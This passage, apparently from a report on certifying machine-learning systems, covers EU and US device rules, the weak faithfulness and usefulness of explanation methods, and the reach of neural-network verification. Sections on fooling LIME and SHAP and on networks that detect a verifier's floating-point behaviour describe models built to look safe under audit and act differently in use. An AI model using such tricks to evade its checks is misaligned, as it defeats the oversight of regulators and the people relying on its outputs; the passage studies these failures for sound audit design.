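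Repeated attempts weaken the threshold further. A network whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the sensitivity test by luck. If the maker produces ten such versions and tests each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is about 22% (1 − 0.975¹⁰). A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the threshold with each one.

The plan sets out a procedure for dealing with change. If X-ray machines improve or the patients become older, the maker can retrain the network under rules the FDA has already examined. A proof about one fixed network would not cover the retrained weights, so the maker would have to redo it after every update.

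### The European route

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs the chest X-ray classifier. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. A notified body must therefore assess it before sale. Only low-risk software in class I can usually be sold on its maker's own declaration that it complies.

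The regulation requires repeatable, reliable performance in line with the intended use, a clinical evaluation, and surveillance after the device is sold. It imposes no general duty to explain an output. As in the United States, the evidence consists mainly of clinical data and records of development and risk management.

The AI Act adds its own requirements to these. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of national authorities, and the EU's AI Board explained the overlap in their June 2025 guidance, MDCG 2025-6. An AI device is high-risk under the Act if a notified body has to assess it under device law. The classifier is therefore high-risk, while most class I software is not. The maker can keep one technical file and one quality management system for both laws, and the notified body checks both sets of requirements in one assessment.

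For the classifier, the Act mainly adds rules on data, automatic logging, human oversight and outputs that users can interpret. The Act also has a counterpart to the American change plans. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker set out in advance and included in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment under the Act. Patients normally have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a diagnosis made with the classifier, because that right covers only the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III.

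The July 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's duties for medical devices, but a pending reform of device law could matter more. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to the part of the Act that already covers aviation. The Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices directly, though the Commission could write them into the device rules. Until it did, makers would have no direct duty under the Act to provide outputs that doctors can interpret, and the European approach would move closer to the American one.

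## Whether explanations are accurate and useful

Popular post-hoc methods often misrepresent how the model works, and most of the evidence suggests that explanations do little to help people notice when a model is wrong.

### Saliency maps that ignored the model

If a saliency map explains a network, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and redrawing the maps at each stage. Two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps no matter how many layers were randomized.

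In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise their training images, and did no better than chance on new ones. But the Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still marked most of the digit. They also ran an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps. People who expect a network to use the bird in a photo will find an outline of the bird convincing, whether or not the network used it.

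Two other methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, passed both tests. An authority could reasonably ask applicants for these tests because they are easy to run. Passing them shows only that a map depends on the model, and the map can still describe the model inaccurately.

### One prediction, several explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it weighing against refusal. The team then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, who in 86% of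 their answers either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know which explanation to believe.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. *GRANITE* (2026) addresses two sources of disagreement, namely how methods treat features that act together and how they treat correlated features. The earlier SHAP example shows the first. Features A and B raised a patient's risk from 0.10 to 0.60, and SHAP credited A with 0.30 and B with 0.20. A method that removes one feature at a time from the full model would credit A with 0.40 and B with 0.30, because each removal also destroys the joint effect. Both pairs of numbers describe the model correctly, but they measure different things. *GRANITE* reduces such disagreements by dividing the cases into regions where the effects of interaction and correlation are small.

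### Opposite models with the same explanation

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants by income alone. The applicant earns €30,000, and the bank compares her with a reference group in which half the people earn €10,000 and half earn €50,000. Here are two models the bank might have:

| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| €25,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
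| €30,000 (the applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| €35,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| €50,000 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

With a single feature, the SHAP value is the applicant's score minus the average score of the reference group. Under both models this is 0.60 − 0.40 = +0.20, so her income counts in her favor in both explanations. But a higher income would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such pairs are everywhere. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference average. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, another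 common method. If the model can be as flexible as an ordinary neural network, then for any two behaviours near the applicant there are models that differ in exactly that way and share the same attribution. Anyone who has to tell rising models from falling ones by the attribution alone therefore faces the limit

(chance of recognising a rising model) + (chance of recognising a falling model) ≤ 1

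in the worst case. A coin toss also reaches 1.

Worst-case failures might be rare or absent in trained models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both questions. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME, could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

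SHAP's number is still correct despite the theorem. The applicant's income did raise her score by 0.20 compared with the reference group, but it is a mistake to read that number as a prediction of what would happen if her income changed. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model many times on changed inputs. Here one extra run is enough, since at €35,000 model A returns 0.65 and model B returns 0.55.

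*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. To avoid the problem, it proposes scoring groups of features instead of individual ones.

### Choosing a test of faithfulness

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much explanations change when someone sorts a continuous feature into bands, for example by recording an age of 43 as "40 to 49". The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in up to 94% of cases the SHAP values changed substantially while the class stayed the same. The sizes of the attributions changed more than the order of the features. LIME's explanations mostly changed no more than they do between two runs on the same case, though that variation between runs is also a form of instability.

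*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of altering those features. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the correlation was about 0.26 for the size of a feature's effect and close to zero for its direction. The weights of a linear classifier predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

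Such results depend on the test, and the tests also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three are easy to illustrate. Sufficiency keeps only the stated reason and checks how far the model's score falls. Comprehensiveness removes the stated reason and checks the same thing. Suppose a model gives an applicant a risk score of 0.9 because of a bankruptcy, a low income and a large loan:

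| What the model sees | Risk score |
|---|---|
| All three facts | 0.9 |
| Only the bankruptcy | 0.6 |
| Only the large loan | 0.3 |
| Everything except the bankruptcy | 0.8 |
| Everything except the large loan | 0.6 |

If the bank may give only one reason, the bankruptcy is the better choice by sufficiency, because keeping only the bankruptcy lowers the score by 0.3, while keeping only the large loan lowers it by 0.6. The large loan is the better choice by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.3, while removing the bankruptcy lowers it by 0.1. US lenders face this choice because the law requires them to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons.

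Shanklin and colleagues think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation can settle some of them. A certification authority should therefore name the test in advance, so that an applicant can't pick a flattering one. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists a test of whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, which complete methods such as SHAP pass automatically.

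Madsen and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which an attribution must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of a stated set of changes. This is close to a specification an applicant could test. They also point out that methods like LIME often query the model on inputs unlike any real data.

### When the applicant supplies the explanation

The applicant for a certificate usually produces the explanations and wants the authority to approve the system. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows that a dishonest applicant can manipulate these explanations. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases that often look different from real records, so a model can be built to discriminate against real people but give unbiased outputs when probed. The paper tested models that decided purely by race or sex, using data on reoffending, crime and credit,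 and reports that the explanations did not flag race or sex as important.

The deception affected only the explanations. The models still discriminated on real cases, so an auditor who compared their decisions by race or sex would have seen the bias at once.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes situations in which everyone wants the same thing, such as a team debugging its own model, from those in which interests conflict, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. There is usually no single true reason for a complicated model's output, so the bank can choose among many defensible explanations without cheating, and it has a strong incentive to choose one that the customer can't contest.

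Bordt and colleagues identify four things a provider can choose: the explanation method, its settings, the exact shape of the model and the reference data. The reference data alone can reverse an explanation. If the bank with model A compares the applicant only with people who earn €50,000, her attribution becomes 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10, and her income now appears to have hurt her. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models that agree in their predictions can receive different SHAP attributions, so a maker with several equally accurate models could submit the one with the most respectable explanations.

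Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with enough access to test a system's explanations properly would usually do better to test its decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave the user of a black box any discretion must forbid the black box and require a readable or otherwise constrained model.

This argument is somewhat weaker for certification than for a rejected loan. An aircraft maker deals with the same authority for decades and has much to lose from giving it a misleading explanation. The authority can also specify the method, settings and reference data before anyone sees the results. But confirming those results requires access to the model, which the EU AI Act gives outside bodies only as a last resort. Where providers assess themselves, nobody with a different interest examines the explanations.

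### Doctors and a biased model

To be useful, even a faithful explanation has to change what its reader does. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known randomised test of this in medicine. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

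Each clinician was to see nine cases. Two came without AI, and the clinicians' baseline accuracy on these was 73.0%. Six came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The last came with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

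The biased models made crude mistakes. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. The explanations were heat maps of the X-ray, and for the biased models they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
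|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, but the interval ran from −2.7 to +7.2, so they may not have helped. Even a gain of 7.2 points would not have offset the 11.3-point drop in accuracy that the biased model caused. Most of that drop was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed illnesses the patients did not have.

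Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations they considered obvious and expected clinicians to notice the fault. These clinicians presumably knew that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, just as Caruana's colleagues knew that asthma is dangerous. The difference may be that Caruana's team was studying the model, while the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient. The study was a web survey and its participants were younger than average, so clinicians on a ward might behave differently. People who used the biased model every day might also come to distrust it, but three cases were probably too few to show this.

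### Later trials and meta-analyses

Newer experiments have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. They missed about six in ten of the AI's errors either way, which is a poor result for the human oversight that the EU AI Act requires.

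Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with an AI model's estimates, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some participants did worse with explanations than without. Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence without significantly changing their trust in the model. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians could have improved most by relying on it more.

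Ten people are too few to detect a small effect, but larger syntheses also find little benefit from explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support, but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone, a comparison that included 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

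*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians. Heat maps and similar explanations often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. Explanations that showed similar cases or named medical concepts looked more promising, though the evidence is fragile, according to the review.

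The most hopeful finding is that people working with AI did better in studies that gave them feedback as well as explanations. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the same experiments for whether participants learned the right answer after each case. When studies gave explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better partner. When they gave both, it did about 0.3 standard deviations better.

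That second estimate is uncertain, because it comes from only 24 of the 370 results and its interval includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the difference. Still, it is plausible that people need to see a model fail before they can recognise a bad explanation. Radiologists may not find out for months whether a suspicious shadow was cancer, and a device maker can't easily shorten that delay.

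Some studies favour explanations. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts who first received an explanation of an AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated tasks to the AI more often and more effectively. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. A regulator therefore can't assume that a given explanation is useless, but the average results are too weak for a maker to claim a safety benefit without testing its explanations on its own users.

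### Whether to require explanations at all

Two critiques from 2021 reached a stronger conclusion about medicine. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision. A heat map may show that a network responded to part of a lung without showing which feature there it responded to, and the doctor will tend to assume a sensible medical reason. They called instead for "rigorous internal and external validation" (quoted by Nicolson and colleagues) and warned against requiring explanations for medical AI.

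Boris Babic and colleagues argued that post-hoc explanations are only a substitute for understanding, because they rationalise an output. They wanted regulators such as the FDA to focus on whether a device is safe and effective, using clinical trials where appropriate. Jabbour's results, two years later, fit both critiques well.

Defenders of readable models can accept most of this. A readable model's explanations are part of the model, so its maker can't choose a convenient one after training, and scrambling the weights would change them. But a readable model can still fail to help its users. The model in Nicolson's study worked like the bird classifiers that Rudin points to, yet its explanations produced no significant benefit over the estimates alone. Krishna and colleagues mention earlier work in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting mistakes.

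Explanations are more valuable to developers. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that they can help in building and auditing models, and Bordt and colleagues consider debugging a proper use because nobody on the team gains from a misleading answer. A developer can look at hundreds of heat maps, notice that a network keeps responding to bone density, and confirm this by testing the network on patients of different ages. However, Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which explanations were ineffective at revealing spurious correlations. A certification authority could give developers credit for finding a fault with the help of an explanation and confirming it with a test, but not for submitting explanations in which nobody found anything.

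Finally, explanations may be worth requiring even if they never make a system safer. Someone who is refused a loan has an interest in knowing why and being able to object, and the EU's Court of Justice has recognised a right to such information. Accuracy matters more for this purpose than for safety, because a false reason may hide the person's grounds for objecting. Counterfactuals suit this purpose better than attributions because they are easier to verify. But the bank can still choose which of many true counterfactuals to offer, and it may prefer one about income to one about a postcode.

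## What proofs cover and how far they scale

Engineers can now prove, often within seconds, useful properties of small networks that take a few sensor readings as input. For networks that take images as input, they can mostly prove only that slight changes to a particular image don't change the output. Even a complete proof about a network may not show that the aircraft or hospital using it is safe.

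### A network that estimates bearing life

In a joint project called ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Ground crews use the estimate to plan maintenance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which presents the April 2023 report, formal methods can help applicants meet several of the agency's learning-assurance objectives, including those on stability and robustness.

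*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Collins team checked a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft equipment. The properties they checked included stability, meaning that a small change in the sensor readings changes the estimate only slightly, and monotonicity, meaning roughly that the estimated life should not rise as the signs of wear increase.

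The team wanted these properties to hold for all inputs, but the network takes hundreds of numbers as input, so they proved the properties in a small region around each point of the test dataset. They combined abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes interval arithmetic, with a search for counterexamples in simulation. The method worked, but the proofs don't cover inputs far from every test point. The team left it to later work to establish how well the local properties approximate the global ones.

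EASA concluded that the tools must scale further before applicants can use them on machine learning. Its follow-up project, MLEAP, also studied speech recognition, damage inspection and collision avoidance, and reached a similar view. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) found that engineers can usually verify robustness only locally, unless a network has few inputs. It recommends combining proofs with statistical tests, which cover more of the input space but give weaker assurance.

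### A collision-avoidance network that had already flown

Verification can also expose faults in a network that seems to work. Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, on the Boeing collision-avoidance network that failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft. The network was small, with eight inputs and two hidden layers of 64 nodes, and engineers had already flight-tested it with two aircraft.

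The network was supposed to keep the aircraft at least 2,000 metres from an intruder. Proving this for a whole flight was too hard, so the team asked about a single moment. If the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart, can the network choose a turn that brings them closer when a different turn would not? For two aircraft at the same speed, with the intruder on the right, the distance shrinks when

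turn in the next second > intruder's heading − own heading

where turns to the right count as positive. The geometry behind this condition involves sines and cosines, but the condition itself is linear, so Marabou can check it. The aircraft can turn by at most 3 degrees a second, so the network's choice matters only when the headings differ by less than that. The team sampled intruder positions from straight ahead to directly behind and found a violation for every one.

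They also examined six kinds of encounter in which the correct manoeuvre was clear, and the network did what they expected in only one. In a separate robustness test, changing the inputs by 0.02 on their normalised scale was enough to switch a strong left turn to a right turn.

The team blamed the training, in which the network learned by trial and error in a simulator that rarely produced these situations. A few test flights would rarely produce them either. The counterexamples prove nothing about the rest of the network's behaviour, but engineers can add them to the training data.

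### Bounding the error everywhere

An applicant would have much stronger evidence if it could prove a limit on the network's error at every point of the operational design domain. Clavière (2025), in *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, presents a method from Collins for doing this. It works for networks that approximate a function with few inputs, each with a known range:

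1. Divide the input space into regions.
2. For each region, state the property that the network's error stays below a chosen limit at every point.
3. Run a verifier on each region.
4. Where the proof fails, sample or generate more data, divide the region further and try again.

Suppose that in one region the correct cruise altitude rises steadily from 30,000 to 30,400 feet, and a verifier proves that the network's output lies between 29,900 and 30,450 feet. The error is then at most 500 feet, the distance from 29,900 to 30,400. If the limit is 300 feet, the engineers split the region in half. In the lower half, the correct altitude runs from 30,000 to 30,200 feet. If the verifier proves that the output there stays between 29,950 and 30,230 feet, the error is at most 250 feet and this half passes.

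Clavière contrasts this with statistical bounds on generalisation, which hold only with a stated confidence. Galibert and colleagues found that such bounds can be precise for moderately sized networks but are inconclusive for deep ones. The Collins method gives certainty, but the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of inputs, as it does for any method that splits the inputs.

The engineers also need to know how the correct answer changes between their data points. In the example, they know that it rises steadily, but there is no such rule for how the correct answer changes from one chest X-ray to another.

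### What the best tools can settle

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost, and each question has a time limit. A tool settles a question by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The latest results come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. This selection shows how the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, did on different networks:

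| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Bearing life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes on average | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 62% |
| Photos in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80% |
| Photos in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 89% |
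| Traffic signs (binary networks) | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 80%, all counterexamples |
| Large photos (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

In 2017, Reluplex took hours to answer some questions about ACAS Xu and never finished others. Three tools now answer all 186 within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds on many of them.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest in the table, but in some of its questions only one pixel can change. The vision transformers are tiny, but they multiply computed values together, which is harder to bound than the ReLU. The percentages also depend on how people chose the questions. For the transformers and both sets of photos, they left out images that a simple method could already verify, so the tools would do better on ordinary images.

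α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. Nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and without these the share is 91%. The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools and 16 main sets of questions, and a year later there were 13 tools and 24 sets. Second place went to Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers built in two months by having Claude write the code.

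An authority should be cautious about accepting a verifier's proofs without an independent check. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. The organisers can refute a false proof only with a valid counterexample, and the people who set these questions had removed most images with known counterexamples. The results therefore cannot show whether ACT's extra proofs are correct, though ACT did give wrong answers on other questions. In the long term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that another program can check.

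### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no change within a given radius alters the label. A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by up to two steps on a 256-level scale. Ladner and colleagues report certified accuracy for networks trained with state-of-the-art methods to make such proofs easier.

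| Images | Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and good networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of them correctly. Certifiable networks are therefore much less accurate, especially at the larger radius. A hospital would be unwise to accept a classifier that misses many more collapsed lungs to get a guarantee against invisible changes in brightness, unless it expected someone to tamper with its images.

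The undecided cases show that the verifier, as well as the network, limits what an applicant can prove. The wide CIFAR-10 network could be robust on as many as 74.6% of the images (60.3% + 14.3%), more than the 72.6% possible for the standard one. But the verifier proved robustness on more images for the standard network, so an authority that counted only proofs would prefer that network. The verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and over all six networks in the study it spent about 35 days of computing time on cases it never decided.

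### Fog, new scanners and other real changes

Small, independent changes to pixels are easy to specify, but they are rarely what makes a system fail in use. Fog that moves every pixel 30% of the way to white changes a black pixel by about 76/255, 38 times the radius of 2/255. Enlarging the radius to 76/255 does not help, because that radius would also allow patterns that hide the object completely, and no classifier could be right about all of them.

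Engineers can instead describe the change they care about. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a simple model of fog is

x′ = (1 − t)x + t

with t between 0 and 0.3. The engineers put this formula in front of the network and ask the verifier about every value of t. The image has thousands of pixels, but only one number varies. Real fog is thicker for distant objects, so a useful formula would be more complicated.

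A second network can generate the images when nobody has a formula for them. One VNN-COMP task uses such a network for an aircraft that taxis by camera. The generator turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers describing the surroundings into an image, and the controller responds to that image. The verifier treats the two networks as a single network with four inputs. Nine tools settled all 60 questions in this task. Another task involves slanting handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 of its questions.

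These proofs cover only the images that the formula or the generator can produce. To model a new X-ray scanner, engineers would need images from that scanner, which they could also use for ordinary tests. The proofs can also be limited to tiny changes. In a task about camera movement, α,β-CROWN proved that the label stays the same in 93 of 100 cases. But typical movements were a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, much less than a robot's camera moves when the robot drives.

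Text has a similar problem. For one task, researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, turned them into points with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box around the points. They then used tools to check whether the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The tools found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new rewording may fall outside the box that a proof covers.

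### Rounding errors

Most proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every step. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed that a proof can therefore fail to hold for the deployed network. They built networks that detect the precision and order of the computer's calculations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

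A network can detect the order in which a computer adds numbers by computing a simple sum. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format has too few digits to store the difference. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A node that computes this sum could output 0 on the verifier's computer and 1 on the aircraft's, where the 1 would switch on a harmful behaviour.

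Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a trap, but a dishonest supplier could build one. Results can also be unreliable for networks built in good faith when an output lies very close to a limit. The competition's organisers tightened their rules in 2026 because a tool could previously report a near miss as a counterexample. They now run each reported counterexample on a fixed version of standard software, but acknowledge that another computer might give a different result in borderline cases.

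Engineers can include the rounding in the proof. If they show that rounding on the aircraft's computer changes each score by at most 0.001, then a proof that the correct label leads by more than 0.002 guarantees that it will still have the highest score after rounding. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for proofs based on a limit to how fast a network's output can change.

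Szász and colleagues argue that guarantees for deployed networks take far more computation than guarantees for ideal ones. They also note that the computing environment may be partly random, as when a graphics processor adds numbers in a different order on each run. An avionics maker can avoid much of this difficulty by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of calculation, and verifying that exact configuration.

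### From the network to the aircraft

The usual ACAS Xu properties cover only the network's advice, so *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed a benchmark that includes the moving aircraft.

In closed-loop verification, the tool starts with a set of possible positions and speeds. It works out all the advice the network could give for them, calculates where the aircraft could be a moment later, and repeats the process. If none of the resulting sets contains a collision, the system is safe for that period. Each step overestimates somewhat, as interval arithmetic does, so after many steps the sets may become too large to prove anything.

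Some methods avoid following the whole flight. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* identifies the critical states in which the network's choice determines whether the aircraft will be safe later. Exhaustively checking only these states is enough to guarantee safety for a large part of the state space.

Another approach is to find a set of safe states that the system can never leave. The verifier only has to show that one step from any state in the set stays in the set, and safety then follows for all time. VNN-COMP includes 12 such questions about systems described by two to six numbers, and three tools settled them all. Two tools settled all 80 questions in a related task on the stability of a small drone. But a neural network also approximated the drone's motion, so how well the proofs apply to the real drone depends on how closely that network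 matches it.

Closed-loop verification remains a smaller field. In its 2026 competition, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, according to EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026). The proofs also depend on assumptions about the environment, so a proof that assumes an intruder holds its course does not apply if the intruder turns.

### What makes a component provable

A learned component is a good candidate for proof if it has few inputs, a reference function that gives the right answer, and a domain with clear limits. The examples differ greatly in these respects:

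| Component | Inputs | Source of right answers | Limits of the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | The original table | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
| Cruise altitude | A few flight values | The conventional algorithm | Ranges of weight, wind and temperature |
| Bearing life | 400–800 | Records of worn bearings | Ranges of sensor readings |
| Chest X-ray classifier | Tens of thousands of pixels | Radiologists' labels | No precise limits |

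Engineers may not need a verifier if a network has few enough inputs. Cofer suggests rounding the inputs to values that appear in the training data. If a network has five inputs and each can take only 20 values, a computer can test all 3.2 million possible cases.

Cofer would accept simple networks up to assurance level A if their makers could show by proofs, mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing that the networks have no unintended behaviour. This goes further than EASA or the draft joint standard currently allows. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues are stricter about networks that compress existing functions. In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, they hold that nobody can certify such networks for aircraft without exhaustively verifying their safety. That is reasonable for collision avoidance, but the FAA's agreement on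 the cruise-altitude network shows that an advisory function can need less. Kirov (2026), in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, expects formal methods to play a large role in bringing machine learning on board aircraft.

Aviation could also do without most of these simple networks because, as Cofer notes, conventional alternatives exist. Learning is most valuable for interpreting camera images, where engineers have no reference function against which to prove the network correct.

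## Explanations that come with a guarantee

An authority can use both explanations and proofs. Researchers can now prove that the stated reasons for an output are enough to produce it, and they can use their understanding of a network to shorten a proof of its accuracy. Some also hope to use that understanding to estimate how often a network will fail in ways too rare to find by testing.

### Reasons that provably suffice

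Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income is high and either her debt is low or she has a guarantor. Anna has a high income, low debt and no guarantor. If her income and debt stay as they are, the bank will approve her loan whether or not she finds a guarantor. Neither fact would be enough alone. Her income and her debt together form an abductive explanation, a set of features that guarantees the output whatever the others do, and in which every feature is needed. For a classifier f and an input x, the set H must satisfy

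f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on all the features in H

and no smaller part of H may satisfy it too. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, surveys the field that he, Ignatiev and others built on this idea. He argues that less rigorous explanation methods foster distrust when people use them in safety-critical settings.

Now suppose Beth has a high income, low debt and a guarantor. Her approval has two abductive explanations, because her income is enough when combined with either the low debt or the guarantor. The table compares these explanations with SHAP values, calculated with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and on the assumption that each feature is favourable for half of all applicants, independently of the others.

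| Applicant | Abductive explanations | SHAP: income | SHAP: debt | SHAP: guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | income and debt | +0.42 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
| Beth | income and debt; income and guarantor | +0.46 | +0.08 | +0.08 |

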